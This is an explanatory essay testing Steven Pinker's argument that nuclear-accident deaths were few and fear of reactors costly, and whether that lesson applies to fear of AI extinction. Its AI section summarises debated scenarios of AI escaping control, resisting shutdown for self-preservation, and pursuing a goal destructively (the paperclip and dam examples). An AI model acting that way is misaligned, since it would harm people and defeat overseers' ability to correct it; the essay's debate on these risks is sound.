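# Nuclear accident deaths, public fear, and what they imply about fear of AI

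## What does Steven Pinker take nuclear accidents to show about fear of AI?

The three best-known nuclear power accidents are the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the explosion of a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and the meltdown of three reactors at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, after a tsunami knocked out the plant's cooling. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard University, argues that these accidents killed far fewer people than the public believes and that fear of nuclear power has done more harm than the accidents did. He thinks that people who fear human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) risk a similar mistake.

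Pinker studies language, vision and social relations, but he is also known for books that use long-run statistics to argue that human life has improved. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he credits the improvement to reason, science and humanism, ideals he associates with the eighteenth-century Enlightenment. By his figures, world life expectancy has risen from 30 to 71 years since then, and the share of people in extreme poverty has fallen from almost 90 percent to less than 10 percent. He thinks progress is possible but not automatic. In his view, people can solve their problems if they can tell which ones are serious, but they are bad at judging that.

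Pinker attributes much of the trouble to the availability heuristic, which means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Progressophobia*, the book's fourth chapter, he notes that tornadoes kill about fifty Americans a year and asthma over four thousand, yet people think tornadoes kill more, because they make better television. He told the Harvard Gazette that when people are asked whether the world is getting more dangerous, they think of the latest terrorist attack instead of the FBI's figures, which showed violent crime falling over 25 years. Pinker's remedy is to count, which he also considers the morally better habit because it gives every life the same weight, however near or photogenic the victim.

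### The nuclear claims

Pinker discusses nuclear power in *The Environment*, the book's tenth chapter, as part of an argument about climate change. Reactors produce carbon-free electricity around the clock, and he doubts that wind and solar power can replace fossil fuels without them. He says the Chernobyl disaster, which he blames on extraordinary Soviet bungling, killed 31 people directly and caused "a few thousand" early deaths from cancer, on top of the 100,000 natural cancer deaths in the exposed population. He writes that Three Mile Island and Fukushima "killed no one."

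He compares this with the deaths other fuels cause through air pollution and through accidents in mining and transport. By the figures he cites, natural gas kills 38 times as many people per kilowatt-hour as nuclear power, biomass 63 times as many and coal 387 times as many. He puts coal's toll at perhaps a million deaths a year, hardly any of which make the news.

Pinker says people fear nuclear power because it presses "psychological buttons": they fear poisoning, can easily picture a catastrophe, and distrust whatever is unfamiliar and man-made. He thinks the environmental movement and popular culture then amplified the dread. One of his examples is *The China Syndrome*, a film about a meltdown, which opened two weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island.

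Pinker attributes the harm mostly to reactors that countries closed or never built. He wrote in 2018 that the closure of eleven reactors in the United States would cancel all the carbon savings from the country's expansion of solar and wind power. Germany was shutting its nuclear plants and burning coal instead. He also blames regulation for making nuclear power expensive, since its competitors have faced lighter regulation. He and the political scientist Joshua Goldstein had already argued in The Boston Globe's *Inconvenient truths for the environmental movement* that countries that don't build a nuclear plant build a fossil-fuel plant instead, which in most of the world burns coal. If coal is hundreds of times deadlier than nuclear power, fear that blocks reactors causes deaths, although nobody will report them as a nuclear story.

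Pinker later made the Chernobyl claim stronger, saying in an answer published by the Harvard Gazette (2019) that Chernobyl killed fewer people than coal kills every day. This version leaves out the few thousand cancer deaths. A million coal deaths a year is about 2,700 a day, so the comparison holds if Chernobyl killed 31 people but is doubtful if it killed a few thousand. He still said that the Fukushima accident killed no one, but he now mentioned deaths around it and attributed them to the tsunami and "a panicked, unnecessary evacuation." That attributes the evacuation deaths to fear. A longer extract of the same answer, in the John Locke Foundation's *Steven Pinker on the need for factfulness* (2019), begins with a complaint about leaders who judge the world by anecdotes and images. His first example is that one death in a self-driving Tesla makes headlines worldwide, while the 1.25 million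 deaths each year in crashes of human-driven vehicles do not.

### Why he doubts that AI could end humanity

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses the ability to shape its future. Pinker takes some dangers on that scale seriously, and he worries about nuclear weapons even though he is relaxed about nuclear power. In *Existential Threats*, the nineteenth chapter of *Enlightenment Now*, he supposes that the chance of a catastrophic nuclear war is 1 percent a year. The chance of getting through a century without one is then 0.99 to the power of 100, or less than 37 percent, which he calls unacceptable.

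In a newspaper adaptation of that chapter, Pinker describes nuclear war and climate change as real threats that are far from solved. He thinks overpopulation and resource shortages are already easing. He groups AI with the Y2K bug, a flaw in old programs that stored years as two digits and so might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Experts warned that planes would crash, and the world spent about a hundred billion dollars on reprogramming. Almost nothing went wrong, even in the many countries and small businesses that had done nothing to prepare.

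Pinker went over his reasons again in June 2020 in a conversation with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook. Russell thinks advanced AI could escape human control unless researchers change how they design it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the conversation as *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat…* (2020).

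Pinker mainly argues that being intelligent is different from wanting power. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, which does not determine what the goal is. Humans have both intelligence and a desire to dominate because natural selection, a competition for resources and mates, produced both. An AI designed by engineers has no such history. He writes that fearing AI will enslave us because it outthinks us is like fearing that jets will seize our cattle because they outfly eagles.

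A well-known reply to this is that almost any goal seems to give a system a reason to keep itself running, since it can't achieve the goal if it no longer exists. Pinker raised this reply himself in 2020 and called it a fallacy. He said that his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it in a toilet, and that a bee dies after stinging because it evolved to protect the colony, not itself.

He is also unsure that "superintelligence" means anything definite. He sees intelligence as a collection of tools, each with its own knowledge of some part of the world, and thinks a machine can gain such knowledge only by testing ideas against reality. Because faster chips do not make experiments run faster, he rejects the scenario in which an AI improves itself too fast for anyone to stop it. The systems he was describing in 2018 captioned photographs and played Go, and he called each an "idiot savant"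 with little ability to handle problems outside its own task.

In other scenarios, the AI has no lust for power but pursues a goal people gave it with no regard for anything else. It floods a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level, or turns every available atom, including those in human bodies, into paper clips. Pinker calls such stories self-refuting because they require people gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the planet without testing it. They also require an AI that can work out how to transmute elements but misunderstands a simple instruction. Pinker considers balancing conflicting goals and understanding what a speaker meant to be part of intelligence. He told Russell that even a car has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter, because nobody designs one only to get from A to B as fast as possible. In *Enlightenment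 Wars*, Pinker (2019) went further, arguing that an AI "won't be truly intelligent" unless engineers can make it respect human goals, keep it within limits and correct its mistakes.

Pinker expects ordinary engineering to deal with whatever dangers remain. He writes that engineers develop AI step by step, test it before use and keep adjusting it for safety. He is relying on a culture of safety, the engineering practice of looking for ways a system can fail and preventing them before and during use. He borrows Russell's remark that civil engineers just call their work building bridges, rather than building bridges that don't fall down.

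Someone could accept all of this and still argue that a tiny chance of extinction deserves a great deal of effort, because a disaster's probability should be multiplied by its size and the loss would be so large. If extinction would prevent ten thousand trillion future lives, for example, a one-in-a-trillion chance of it counts as much as ten thousand certain deaths. If the loss is infinite, any chance above zero is infinitely bad. Pinker objects that this reasoning would justify any amount of spending on any danger that is logically possible. His example is a breed of toxic killer gerbils that nibbles everyone to death, which humanity would have to prepare for because nobody can prove that the probability is exactly zero.

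Pinker also distrusts the probabilities that go into the sum. Nobody can replay history thousands of times and count how often it ends badly, so a figure like 0.001 expresses the assessor's own confidence, he writes in the book. He expects the availability heuristic to inflate that confidence.

### Where he joins the two subjects

Pinker does not compare fear of nuclear power with fear of AI in *Enlightenment Now*, though the book contains the material for the comparison. He leaves AI out of his pages on nuclear power, and he never mentions Chernobyl, Three Mile Island or Fukushima in the chapter on existential threats. The two discussions do overlap, because he lists the ease of imagining catastrophes among the causes of nuclear dread and warns in the later chapter that people treat the scenarios they can picture as the probable ones. In both places he refers the reader to Chapter 12, on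 how technology becomes safer. But his examples of false alarms that did real damage are military: the mythical "missile gap" that set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and the fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons that served to justify the invasion of 2003.

Pinker explicitly linked nuclear accidents to fear of AI in the 2020 conversation. He had just argued that the AI scenarios were implausible, then raised the objection that damage on that scale might deserve some concern even if the odds were small. He answered that worry has downsides, and the first he named was that people may stigmatize and abandon a helpful technology, as they had with nuclear power. He called it catastrophic that other countries had not built reactors the way France did, which he said would have gone a long way toward solving climate change. This time he said that Chernobyl killed a fraction of the people who die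 every day from the burning of fossil fuels, a looser comparison than the one with coal alone. He called the reaction to Chernobyl "exactly how we should not deal with the dangers facing humanity."

He next cited genetically modified crops as another technology that worst-case fears had held back. He then said that people clever enough to invent exotic dangers could be working on climate change, pandemics, nuclear war or Alzheimer's disease instead.

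In that conversation, Pinker uses the nuclear case only to answer people who see no harm in being careful, by showing that precaution can do damage. His reasons for thinking AI is safe come from his arguments about goals, intelligence and testing, not from the nuclear case. He agreed with Russell that engineers should test any system thoroughly before giving it control over anything, and objected mainly to the word "existential." He took up the dispute again in autumn 2026, in an exchange with the writer Scott Alexander.

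Pinker's argument, as assembled here from the book and the conversation, has four premises and a conclusion, though he did not set it out in steps in either. The evidence can help answer a question about each premise and about the conclusion.

1. Nuclear accidents have killed few people, far fewer than the fossil fuels that reactors could replace. Whether this is true depends on how many people Chernobyl and Fukushima killed, once the count takes in cancers and evacuations.
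2. The public fears nuclear power out of proportion to those deaths. That calls for an explanation of why people fear it, and of whether they are weighing anything besides the average death toll.
3. The fear has led to harmful policy, such as closing reactors and burning more coal. The question here is what the fear has cost, in lives as well as in carbon.
4. Fear of human extinction by AI is a fear of the same kind, in which a vivid scenario takes the place of evidence. Russell and Alexander both contest this, and it decides whether the nuclear lesson carries over to AI.
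5. Therefore people should discount the fear of extinction by AI and save their worry for dangers like climate change and nuclear war. How large a discount is reasonable, if any, depends on what the nuclear record supports.

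## How many people did Chernobyl and Fukushima kill?

Estimates of how many people Chernobyl killed run from 30 to nearly a million, and much of the disagreement is about what to count. Doctors traced some deaths to the radiation that a particular person received. Other deaths are predictions from models, which use the dose a whole population received to estimate how many extra people will die of cancer but can't identify them. The response to an accident can also kill people, for example when hospital patients die during an evacuation. Pinker's figure of 31 Chernobyl deaths counts those that people could identify at the time, while his "few thousand" comes from a model.

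### The deaths doctors could identify

UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee that assesses research on radiation, reviewed twenty years of evidence in *Health effects due to radiation from the Chernobyl accident* (2011). Two workers died of injuries just after the explosion. Another 134 plant staff and emergency workers developed acute radiation syndrome, an illness caused by a very high dose of radiation over a short time, and 28 of them died within four months. That makes 30 deaths, one fewer than Pinker's figure. No member of the public developed the syndrome.

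The World Health Organization (WHO) gave a higher number in *Chernobyl* (2005), a press release that attributes the deaths of some 50 emergency workers to acute radiation syndrome. That figure probably includes patients who survived the first months and died later. UNSCEAR counted 19 such deaths by 2006, from causes that included cirrhosis, tuberculosis and heart attacks, and does not attribute most of them to radiation.

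Radiation also caused thyroid cancer in people who were children at the time. The reactor released iodine-131, which settled on pasture, passed into cows' milk and collected in the thyroid glands of children who drank it. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so keeping children off fresh milk for a few weeks would have prevented much of the harm, but Soviet farmers got little timely advice. UNSCEAR reports 6,848 thyroid cancers between 1991 and 2005 among people who had been under 18 in 1986, of which 15 had proved fatal.

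By 2015 there were close to 20,000 thyroid cancer cases. In *Evaluation of Data on Thyroid Cancer* (2018), UNSCEAR attributed about a quarter of them to radiation (range 7 to 50 percent). The rest reflect the ageing of the group and better detection. A quarter would be about 5,000 cancers. According to WHO, almost 99 percent of patients in Belarus survived. At that rate, there would be roughly 50 deaths.

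### How a model turns doses into deaths

Almost everyone else received too little radiation to fall ill at the time, and a cancer caused by radiation looks like any other cancer. Forecasters therefore start with the collective dose, the sum of the radiation doses received by everyone in a population, measured in person-sieverts. A sievert is a large dose. A CT scan typically gives about 10 millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert), and natural background radiation gives about 2.4 millisieverts a year.

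The forecasters then apply the linear no-threshold model (LNT), the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, with no dose too small to matter. Suppose a million people receive 10 millisieverts each:

- The collective dose is 1,000,000 × 0.01 sieverts = 10,000 person-sieverts.
- The International Commission on Radiological Protection puts the risk of fatal cancer at 5 percent per sievert, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*.
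- The model therefore predicts 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 deaths.

About 20 percent of people die of cancer, so roughly 200,000 of the million would do so without the accident. Chance alone makes a count of that size vary by about 400 in either direction, and a small difference in smoking could easily change it by more. A study therefore could not confirm the prediction of 500 deaths by finding 500 extra deaths, or refute it by finding no increase.

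The model also predicts 500 deaths if ten million people each receive 1 millisievert. Tiny doses can therefore add thousands of deaths to a projection if the population is large enough.

### Why the projections differ

The best-known projection, 4,000 deaths, comes from the Chernobyl Forum (2005), a group of eight UN bodies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. It covers about 600,000 clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated areas. The Forum expected about 100,000 of these people to die of cancer from other causes. Pinker compares his "few thousand" with the same 100,000, so his figure seems to leave out everyone outside this group. The Forum warned that nobody could reliably assess the number of fatal cancers "with any precision."

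A fuller WHO report in 2006 gave a figure of up to 9,000, as UN News' *UN issues landmark health report on Chernobyl* announced. It included about six million people by adding the less contaminated areas of the three countries. In the same year Cardis and colleagues extended the calculation to 40 European countries with 570 million people. Their briefing, IARC's *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe*, predicts 16,000 deaths by 2065, with an uncertainty range of 6,700 to 38,000. (IARC is WHO's cancer research agency.)

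Lisbeth Gronlund of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, added the rest of the northern hemisphere in *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?* (2011) and estimated 27,000 deaths, with a range of 12,000 to 57,000. The 2006 edition of TORCH (The Other Report on Chernobyl) estimated 30,000 to 60,000. A later edition by the radiation consultant Ian Fairlie, which WISE International summarized, predicts 40,000 deaths in Europe.

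Dividing each toll by its collective dose gives the risk per sievert that it implies.

| Projection | Population | Collective dose (person-sieverts) | Deaths | Implied risk per sievert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chernobyl Forum | 600,000 most exposed | 40,000 | 4,000 | 10% |
| WHO, 2006 | 6 million in three countries | 84,000 | 9,000 | 11% |
| IARC | 570 million in Europe | 285,000 | 16,000 | 5–6% |
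| Gronlund | Northern hemisphere | 465,000 | 27,000 | 6% |
| TORCH, later edition | Europe | 400,000 | 40,000 | 10% |

Most of the rise from 4,000 to 27,000 comes from counting more people. TORCH's estimate is higher than Gronlund's because it assumes that each sievert is almost twice as deadly, though it starts from a smaller dose. With Gronlund's risk figure, TORCH's dose would give about 23,000 deaths.

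Estimates also depend on the period they cover. IARC expected Chernobyl to cause about 41,000 cancer cases in Europe by 2065, including nonfatal ones, but thought only about 5,000 had appeared by 2006. Those were about 0.01 percent of all cancers in Europe since the accident. Apart from thyroid cancer in the most contaminated regions, the agency found no increase in cancer it could clearly attribute to Chernobyl, and it thought national statistics were unlikely ever to show one.

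Greenpeace has given figures from 93,000 to 200,000 for deaths from Chernobyl. Counting more people can't explain figures that high, because even at a death risk of 10 percent per sievert, Gronlund's estimate of the collective dose to the whole Northern Hemisphere gives only 46,500 deaths.

*Chernobyl: Consequences of the Catastrophe for People and the Environment* (2009), by the Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov and two colleagues, gives a much higher estimate of 985,000 premature deaths. At 10 percent per sievert, that many cancer deaths would require about twenty times the collective dose that Gronlund used. The book also counts deaths from other causes, but UNSCEAR found no persuasive evidence that radiation had harmed the general population in any way other than by causing thyroid cancer.

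Gronlund discounts the book because its compilation of thousands of publications, mostly in Slavic languages, is hard to follow. The book also concedes that some of its data don't meet "Western scientific protocols." Higher death rates alone would be weak evidence that radiation was the cause. IARC found that adult cancer deaths had increased in Belarus and Ukraine, but deaths from other causes had increased similarly, so radiation is an unlikely explanation.

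### Is the linear no-threshold model right?

UNSCEAR refuses to project deaths at low doses, citing "unacceptable uncertainties." There is reasonable evidence that a sudden dose above 100 millisieverts raises cancer rates in a large population, but the committee found no conclusive evidence of this for adults at much smaller doses, even among Japan's atomic bomb survivors. The six million residents of Chernobyl's contaminated areas received an average of about 9 millisieverts over twenty years. Forecasters have to assume that findings from people who received large, sudden doses also apply to these residents.

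UNSCEAR also worries that people will confuse predicted deaths with identified ones. It does not object to using the model for safety rules, which deliberately include some extra caution.

If radiation is harmless below some threshold dose, most of the deaths in the table will never happen. If small doses are more harmful than a straight line predicts, as some models assume, the table's estimates are too low. In 2006, the US National Academy of Sciences' committee on low-level radiation supported the straight line, concluding that even the smallest dose may slightly raise the risk. IARC and Gronlund both relied on that committee's estimates.

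A common objection is that a dose of radiation does less harm when it is spread over time. In Works in Progress' *How to lie about radiation* (2026), Alex Chalmers and Ben Southwood compare this to drinking beer, where one a night for a year does far less harm than 365 at once. This is a fair criticism of simply adding up doses. But the academy's estimates already include a reduction for doses that are small or arrive slowly, so for the Chernobyl projections the dispute is partly about how large the reduction should be.

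Better evidence may come from the Million Person Study, which follows Americans who received low doses over long periods. Fairlie, who defends the model, thinks the early findings support it, but he acknowledges in nuclear-news' *US Million Person Study on low dose rate exposures to radiation* (2026) that the study has not yet produced an overall risk estimate.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider the model. According to the American Institute of Physics, the order says the model and the rules based on it "lack sound scientific basis." The order is aimed mainly at ALARA, the principle that operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even when they are already below the legal limit. The Department of Energy dropped ALARA in January 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and the NRC proposed doing the same in July.

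The NRC's proposal is milder than the order. It keeps the model but narrows its use, and it leaves the existing dose limits unchanged, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026). Gronlund's former organization opposes the change, noting in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* that the commission confirmed the science behind the model even while weakening the rules. The proposal mostly concerns how much effort operators should spend on avoiding very small doses, and it gives no new reason to revise the Chernobyl projections.

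### Fukushima

Fukushima released roughly a tenth as much radioactivity into the air as Chernobyl, and nobody developed acute radiation syndrome. UNSCEAR reported in 2013 that radiation had killed no one and that it expected no discernible increase in cancer among the public. Its 2020/2021 report reached much the same conclusion. Adults in Fukushima city received about 4 millisieverts on average from the accident, compared with about 170 from natural sources over a lifetime. The accident could still cause some cancer deaths, too few to detect in health statistics, and published predictions range from none to several hundred.

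Japan's government attributes one death to radiation from the Fukushima accident. In 2018 the health ministry accepted that radiation exposure had caused a plant worker's fatal lung cancer and ruled that his family should receive compensation. No medical test can show whether radiation caused a particular cancer, so the ruling doesn't settle the cause. Still, the ruling contradicts Pinker's statement that the accident killed no one.

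Far more people died because of the evacuation. Japan officially classifies deaths caused by evacuation, stress or interrupted care, rather than directly by the disaster, as disaster-related deaths. Fukushima prefecture had recorded 2,129 by February 2017 and has since recorded more than 2,200, which exceeds the number killed directly by the earthquake and tsunami there. The category also includes people who had to leave their homes because of the earthquake or tsunami, so the nuclear accident did not cause all of these deaths. A 2016 media analysis linked 1,368 of them to the accident.

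Some patients died because the evacuation was badly organized. At one hospital in Futaba, near the plant, help took three days to arrive, and 45 patients died after going without enough food, water and medical care. Estimates of deaths during or just after the evacuation journeys range from 34 to somewhat over 50. Most of the victims therefore died later, in shelters and temporary housing, and most were old or already ill.

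There is a good case for including these people in the accident's toll, although Pinker treats them as victims of fear, because they would have stayed at home if the reactors had not melted down. The hospital deaths seem to have resulted more from poor planning than from fear, since a well-prepared evacuation could have moved the patients with doctors and supplies.

Whether the evacuation was unnecessary, as Pinker says, depends on how much radiation it prevented. UNSCEAR estimated that evacuating and sheltering people cut their potential doses by a factor of ten. In April 2011 the US Department of Energy projected that doses in some places up to 50 kilometers from the plant could exceed 20 millisieverts over the following year. The United States would consider relocating people at that dose, which would cause an extra cancer in about one in 500 young adults.

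The linear no-threshold model allows a rough comparison. At a 5 percent risk of death per sievert, the evacuation would have had to prevent about 27,000 person-sieverts of exposure to save 1,368 lives, or 270 millisieverts for each of 100,000 people. A dose of 20 millisieverts is less than a tenth of that, although some people closer to the plant would have received more, and staying for years would have added to everyone's dose. The evacuation, as Japan carried it out, seems likely to have killed more people than it saved.

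The decision to leave was still defensible in the first days, when three reactors at Fukushima were melting down and nobody knew how much more radiation would escape. Pinker's criticism applies better to the following months and years, when officials had measured the contamination and some residents could have gone home sooner.

The pattern was similar at Chernobyl. Soviet authorities moved about 116,000 people out of the most contaminated area soon after the explosion and more than 200,000 others later. According to WHO, the later moves did little to reduce exposure, and relocation was a "deeply traumatic experience." WHO also calls the effect on mental health the accident's largest public health problem. None of the Chernobyl projections includes deaths from relocation or stress.

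### Did Chernobyl kill fewer people than coal kills in a day?

Pinker's figures imply that coal kills roughly 2,700 people a day. That is more than the 30 immediate deaths but fewer than even the lowest projection in the table, so his claim is true only of the immediate deaths. For the claim to hold for a given toll, coal would have to kill 365 times that many people a year.

| Chernobyl toll | Yearly coal deaths needed |
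| --- | --- |
| 30 | 11,000 |
| 4,000 | 1.5 million |
| 9,000 | 3.3 million |
| 16,000 | 5.8 million |
| 27,000 | 9.9 million |
| 40,000 | 14.6 million |

The same thresholds apply to his looser comparison with all fossil fuels. If fossil fuels kill five million people a year, for example, they kill about 13,700 a day. That is more than the 4,000 or 9,000 deaths projected for the most contaminated areas, but fewer than the 16,000 projected for Europe.

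Pinker could have more easily defended a weaker claim. If coal kills a million people a year, it kills 16,000 in six days and 40,000 in about fifteen. Only Yablokov's figure would make Chernobyl's death toll equal to a year of deaths from coal.

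## Why is nuclear power feared, and what has the fear cost?

If nuclear accidents have killed so few people, something other than the death toll must explain why the public fears them. Pinker's explanation is that people overestimate the chance of events they can easily picture. Psychologists began studying this fear in the 1970s, and their results only partly support him.

For *Rating the Risks* (1979), Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein of Decision Research, an Oregon research firm, asked people to rate the risk of thirty activities and technologies, including handguns, vaccinations and power mowers. Each person gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an item scored 200 was judged twenty times as risky.

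Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the thirty activities and technologies. Members of a business and service club ranked it eighth, and professional risk assessors ranked it about twentieth, below swimming and X-rays. The experts' ratings closely followed annual death statistics (a correlation of 0.92), so they seemed to equate risk with annual deaths. The correlation for the lay groups was only 0.50 to 0.62.

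### What the lay groups were rating

Fischhoff recalls that even strong opponents of nuclear power thought it killed very few people in a typical year, so getting the death statistics wrong doesn't seem to explain the lay groups' fear. Opponents differed from supporters in believing it could cause a widespread catastrophe.

The researchers had also asked respondents how many times more people would die in a disastrous year than in an average one. For nuclear power, almost 40 percent gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths, and over a quarter gave answers that implied at least 100,000. The main government study of reactor safety at the time estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and that the odds against it in any year were about two million to one.

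People also rated each hazard on nine qualities, such as whether those exposed had chosen the risk and whether they could control it. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, and two factors accounted for most of the pattern. The first, dread, combines a lack of control with the potential for fatal catastrophe. The second, unfamiliarity, is high for hazards that are new, poorly understood or slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on all the undesirable qualities. It became the standard example of a dread risk, a hazard that people see as uncontrollable, involuntary and potentially catastrophic, and fear more than its average death toll would suggest.

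Radiation alone can't explain why people dreaded nuclear power, because they didn't dread X-rays. *Facts vs. Fears* (1980) suggested that people associate reactors with nuclear weapons.

### Is the fear a mistake?

Some of the estimates were far too high. No projection for Chernobyl based on standard risk figures comes near 100,000 deaths. The estimates above 10,000 are easier to defend, because the government's figure of 3,300 left out later cancers. The wider projections for Chernobyl also run from 16,000 to 40,000. But those deaths would be spread over decades, and Chernobyl's reactor was a more dangerous design than American ones.

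Bad estimates don't fully explain the ranking either. Cars were killing about 50,000 Americans a year. A nuclear disaster that killed 100,000 people would have to happen every other year to match that. Nobody seems to have expected this, yet the League members and students still ranked nuclear power as riskier than cars. They must have been giving extra weight to catastrophe itself, or to something other than deaths.

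There are decent reasons to fear nuclear power. A meltdown can empty whole towns, and the exclusion zone around Chernobyl still covers about 2,600 square kilometers of Ukraine. The Japan Center for Economic Research has put the cost of the Fukushima accident at $330 billion to $750 billion over forty years, most of which will fall on Japanese society instead of the plant's owner. People who live near a reactor may never have agreed to that risk, and they depend on the operator to be honest about it.

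Coal does badly on some of these counts too. Nobody consents to breathing the smoke from a power station, and people downwind have little control over it. Someone who objects to nuclear power because its risks are involuntary should object to coal for the same reason. The loss of land and the risk of sudden catastrophe are better reasons to treat the two differently.

It is also unclear how much to trust experts' probabilities. Slovic and colleagues described a test in which seven prominent engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it. Official reviewers of the reactor safety study were "certain" that it had understated its margins of error.

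Analysts find it especially hard to foresee a single cause that disables several supposedly independent safety systems. This happened at Fukushima, where the tsunami flooded backup generators and other electrical equipment, cutting off the plant's cooling. The physicist John Holdren argued in 1976 that an analysis of something as complex as a reactor is quite likely to contain a serious error. If so, a calculated risk of one in a million depends mostly on which failures the analysts thought of.

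Slovic and colleagues wrote that public fears of nuclear power "should not be viewed as irrational," partly because experts had been wrong before. But they also called nuclear power a "prime candidate" for availability bias, given the heavy media coverage and the vivid images of nuclear war. They thought that even reassurance could backfire. An engineer who lists all the unlikely ways that buried waste might leak may leave listeners thinking that more could go wrong than they had realized.

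Slovic kept this position in *Perception of risk* (1987), where he found both wisdom and error in public attitudes. He also argued that accidents matter as signals. An accident that kills nobody, like Three Mile Island, can still show that operators understand their technology less well than they claimed.

Pinker is right that people had exaggerated ideas of a nuclear disaster, and the availability heuristic probably helps explain why. But he leaves out that people were also answering a different question from the experts, one that average death tolls can't settle.

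### What the fear cost in Germany and Japan

A reasonable fear can still lead to a bad policy. Germany is the clearest test, because it shut working reactors for political reasons. A government of Social Democrats and Greens had negotiated a complete phase-out by 2022, but Angela Merkel's government later allowed the newest reactors to run into the 2030s. After Fukushima, an estimated 250,000 people protested. Merkel's government returned to the 2022 deadline and immediately closed eight of the seventeen reactors.

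Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the phase-out's effect on electricity generation through 2017. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about demand, fuel prices and power plants, then used it to predict what each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. The closures lowered nuclear output by 53 terawatt-hours a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 of those, imports about 10 and gas about 8. Coal generation in Germany stayed roughly level over the period, so the harm came mainly from coal the country would otherwise have stopped burning.

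The economists estimated that pollution from the extra fuel caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year. As a check, they used readings from air monitors near the plants, which gave about half as many deaths. Over almost seven years, the two methods imply between 3,700 and 7,500 deaths. Nobody can identify these victims or those of the cancers predicted from Chernobyl, so anyone who dismisses one set of deaths as merely statistical should be wary of counting the other.

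Their main scenario assumes that Germany would have built just as much wind and solar power without the phase-out. When they assumed that the phase-out had encouraged more wind and solar, the total cost fell from $12.2 billion a year to $10.4 billion. In the published version, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Deaths from air pollution still account for most of that cost.

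At $12 billion a year, the phase-out would cost about $250 billion over 21 years, a third of the highest estimate for Fukushima. For avoiding an accident on that scale to be worth the cost, Germany would have needed a one-in-three chance of having one in that time. Using the published costs, the required chance is roughly 10 to 25 percent. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's reactors together have a 50 percent chance of such an accident every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 percent of those reactors, so its own chance over 21 years would be about 1 percent or lower. That is far too low to justify the cost, unless people put a very high value on avoiding catastrophe as such.

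Another estimate for Germany is much higher. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by the campaign group WePlanet, puts the toll at 24,000 premature deaths by March 2026, by which time Germany had closed all its reactors. Its carbon figure works out at about 63 million tonnes a year, compared with 36 million in the 2020 working paper, so WePlanet evidently assumes that the reactors would have displaced much more fossil fuel.

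In Japan, most of the harm came from higher electricity prices. All of the country's reactors stopped after the Fukushima accident, and utilities replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that prices rose by as much as 38 percent in some regions, people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. It estimates about 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which are home to 28 percent of the population.

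In a later brief, Neidell and colleagues (2020) compared this with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation, a total of 1,362. The city deaths alone are slightly fewer than that total. The claim that the shutdown killed more people than the accident therefore depends on extending the result to the rest of Japan, which would give around 4,600 deaths if everyone responded as the city residents did.

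It also assumes that the reactors could have kept running. Three had just melted down, and Japan had good reason to inspect the others, so only part of the shutdown was an overreaction. But the price effect leaves out some of the harm. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that the government's power-saving campaigns raised deaths on extremely hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning.

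### Deaths per terawatt-hour

A broader comparison divides deaths from accidents and pollution by the electricity produced. Hannah Ritchie's figures for the website Our World in Data, in deaths per terawatt-hour, are 24.6 for coal, 18.4 for oil, 2.8 for gas, 0.04 for wind, 0.03 for nuclear and 0.02 for solar. Her nuclear figure includes the Fukushima evacuation deaths but only 433 deaths from Chernobyl. Readers who prefer a different total for nuclear deaths can divide it by the about 97,000 terawatt-hours that the world's reactors had produced by 2021.

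| Assumed Chernobyl deaths | Nuclear deaths per terawatt-hour | Coal is deadlier by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 433 | 0.03 | 870 |
| 4,000 | 0.07 | 380 |
| 16,000 | 0.19 | 130 |
| 40,000 | 0.44 | 56 |
| 985,000 | 10.2 | 2.4 |

Pinker's own ratio for coal, 387, is close to the ratio based on 4,000 Chernobyl deaths. Nuclear power comes out safer than coal even with Yablokov's figure, and safer than gas with any of the others. This part of Pinker's case therefore hardly depends on the disputed Chernobyl death toll.

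The rates don't show what would have replaced a particular reactor. Closing a reactor causes many deaths if coal replaces it and almost none if wind or solar does. The coal figure also comes from research published in 2007 on European plants, and a plant with better filters would kill fewer people.

### Did fear stop nuclear power?

American utilities stopped ordering reactors before the accidents at Three Mile Island (1979) and Chernobyl (1986), which complicates Pinker's claim that fear also kept countries from building them. Utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 but placed their last order for about three decades in 1978, and by then they had cancelled dozens of earlier ones. Electricity demand had been growing by about 7 percent a year, but growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, so utilities no longer needed as many plants. High interest rates also made slow projects ruinously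 expensive.

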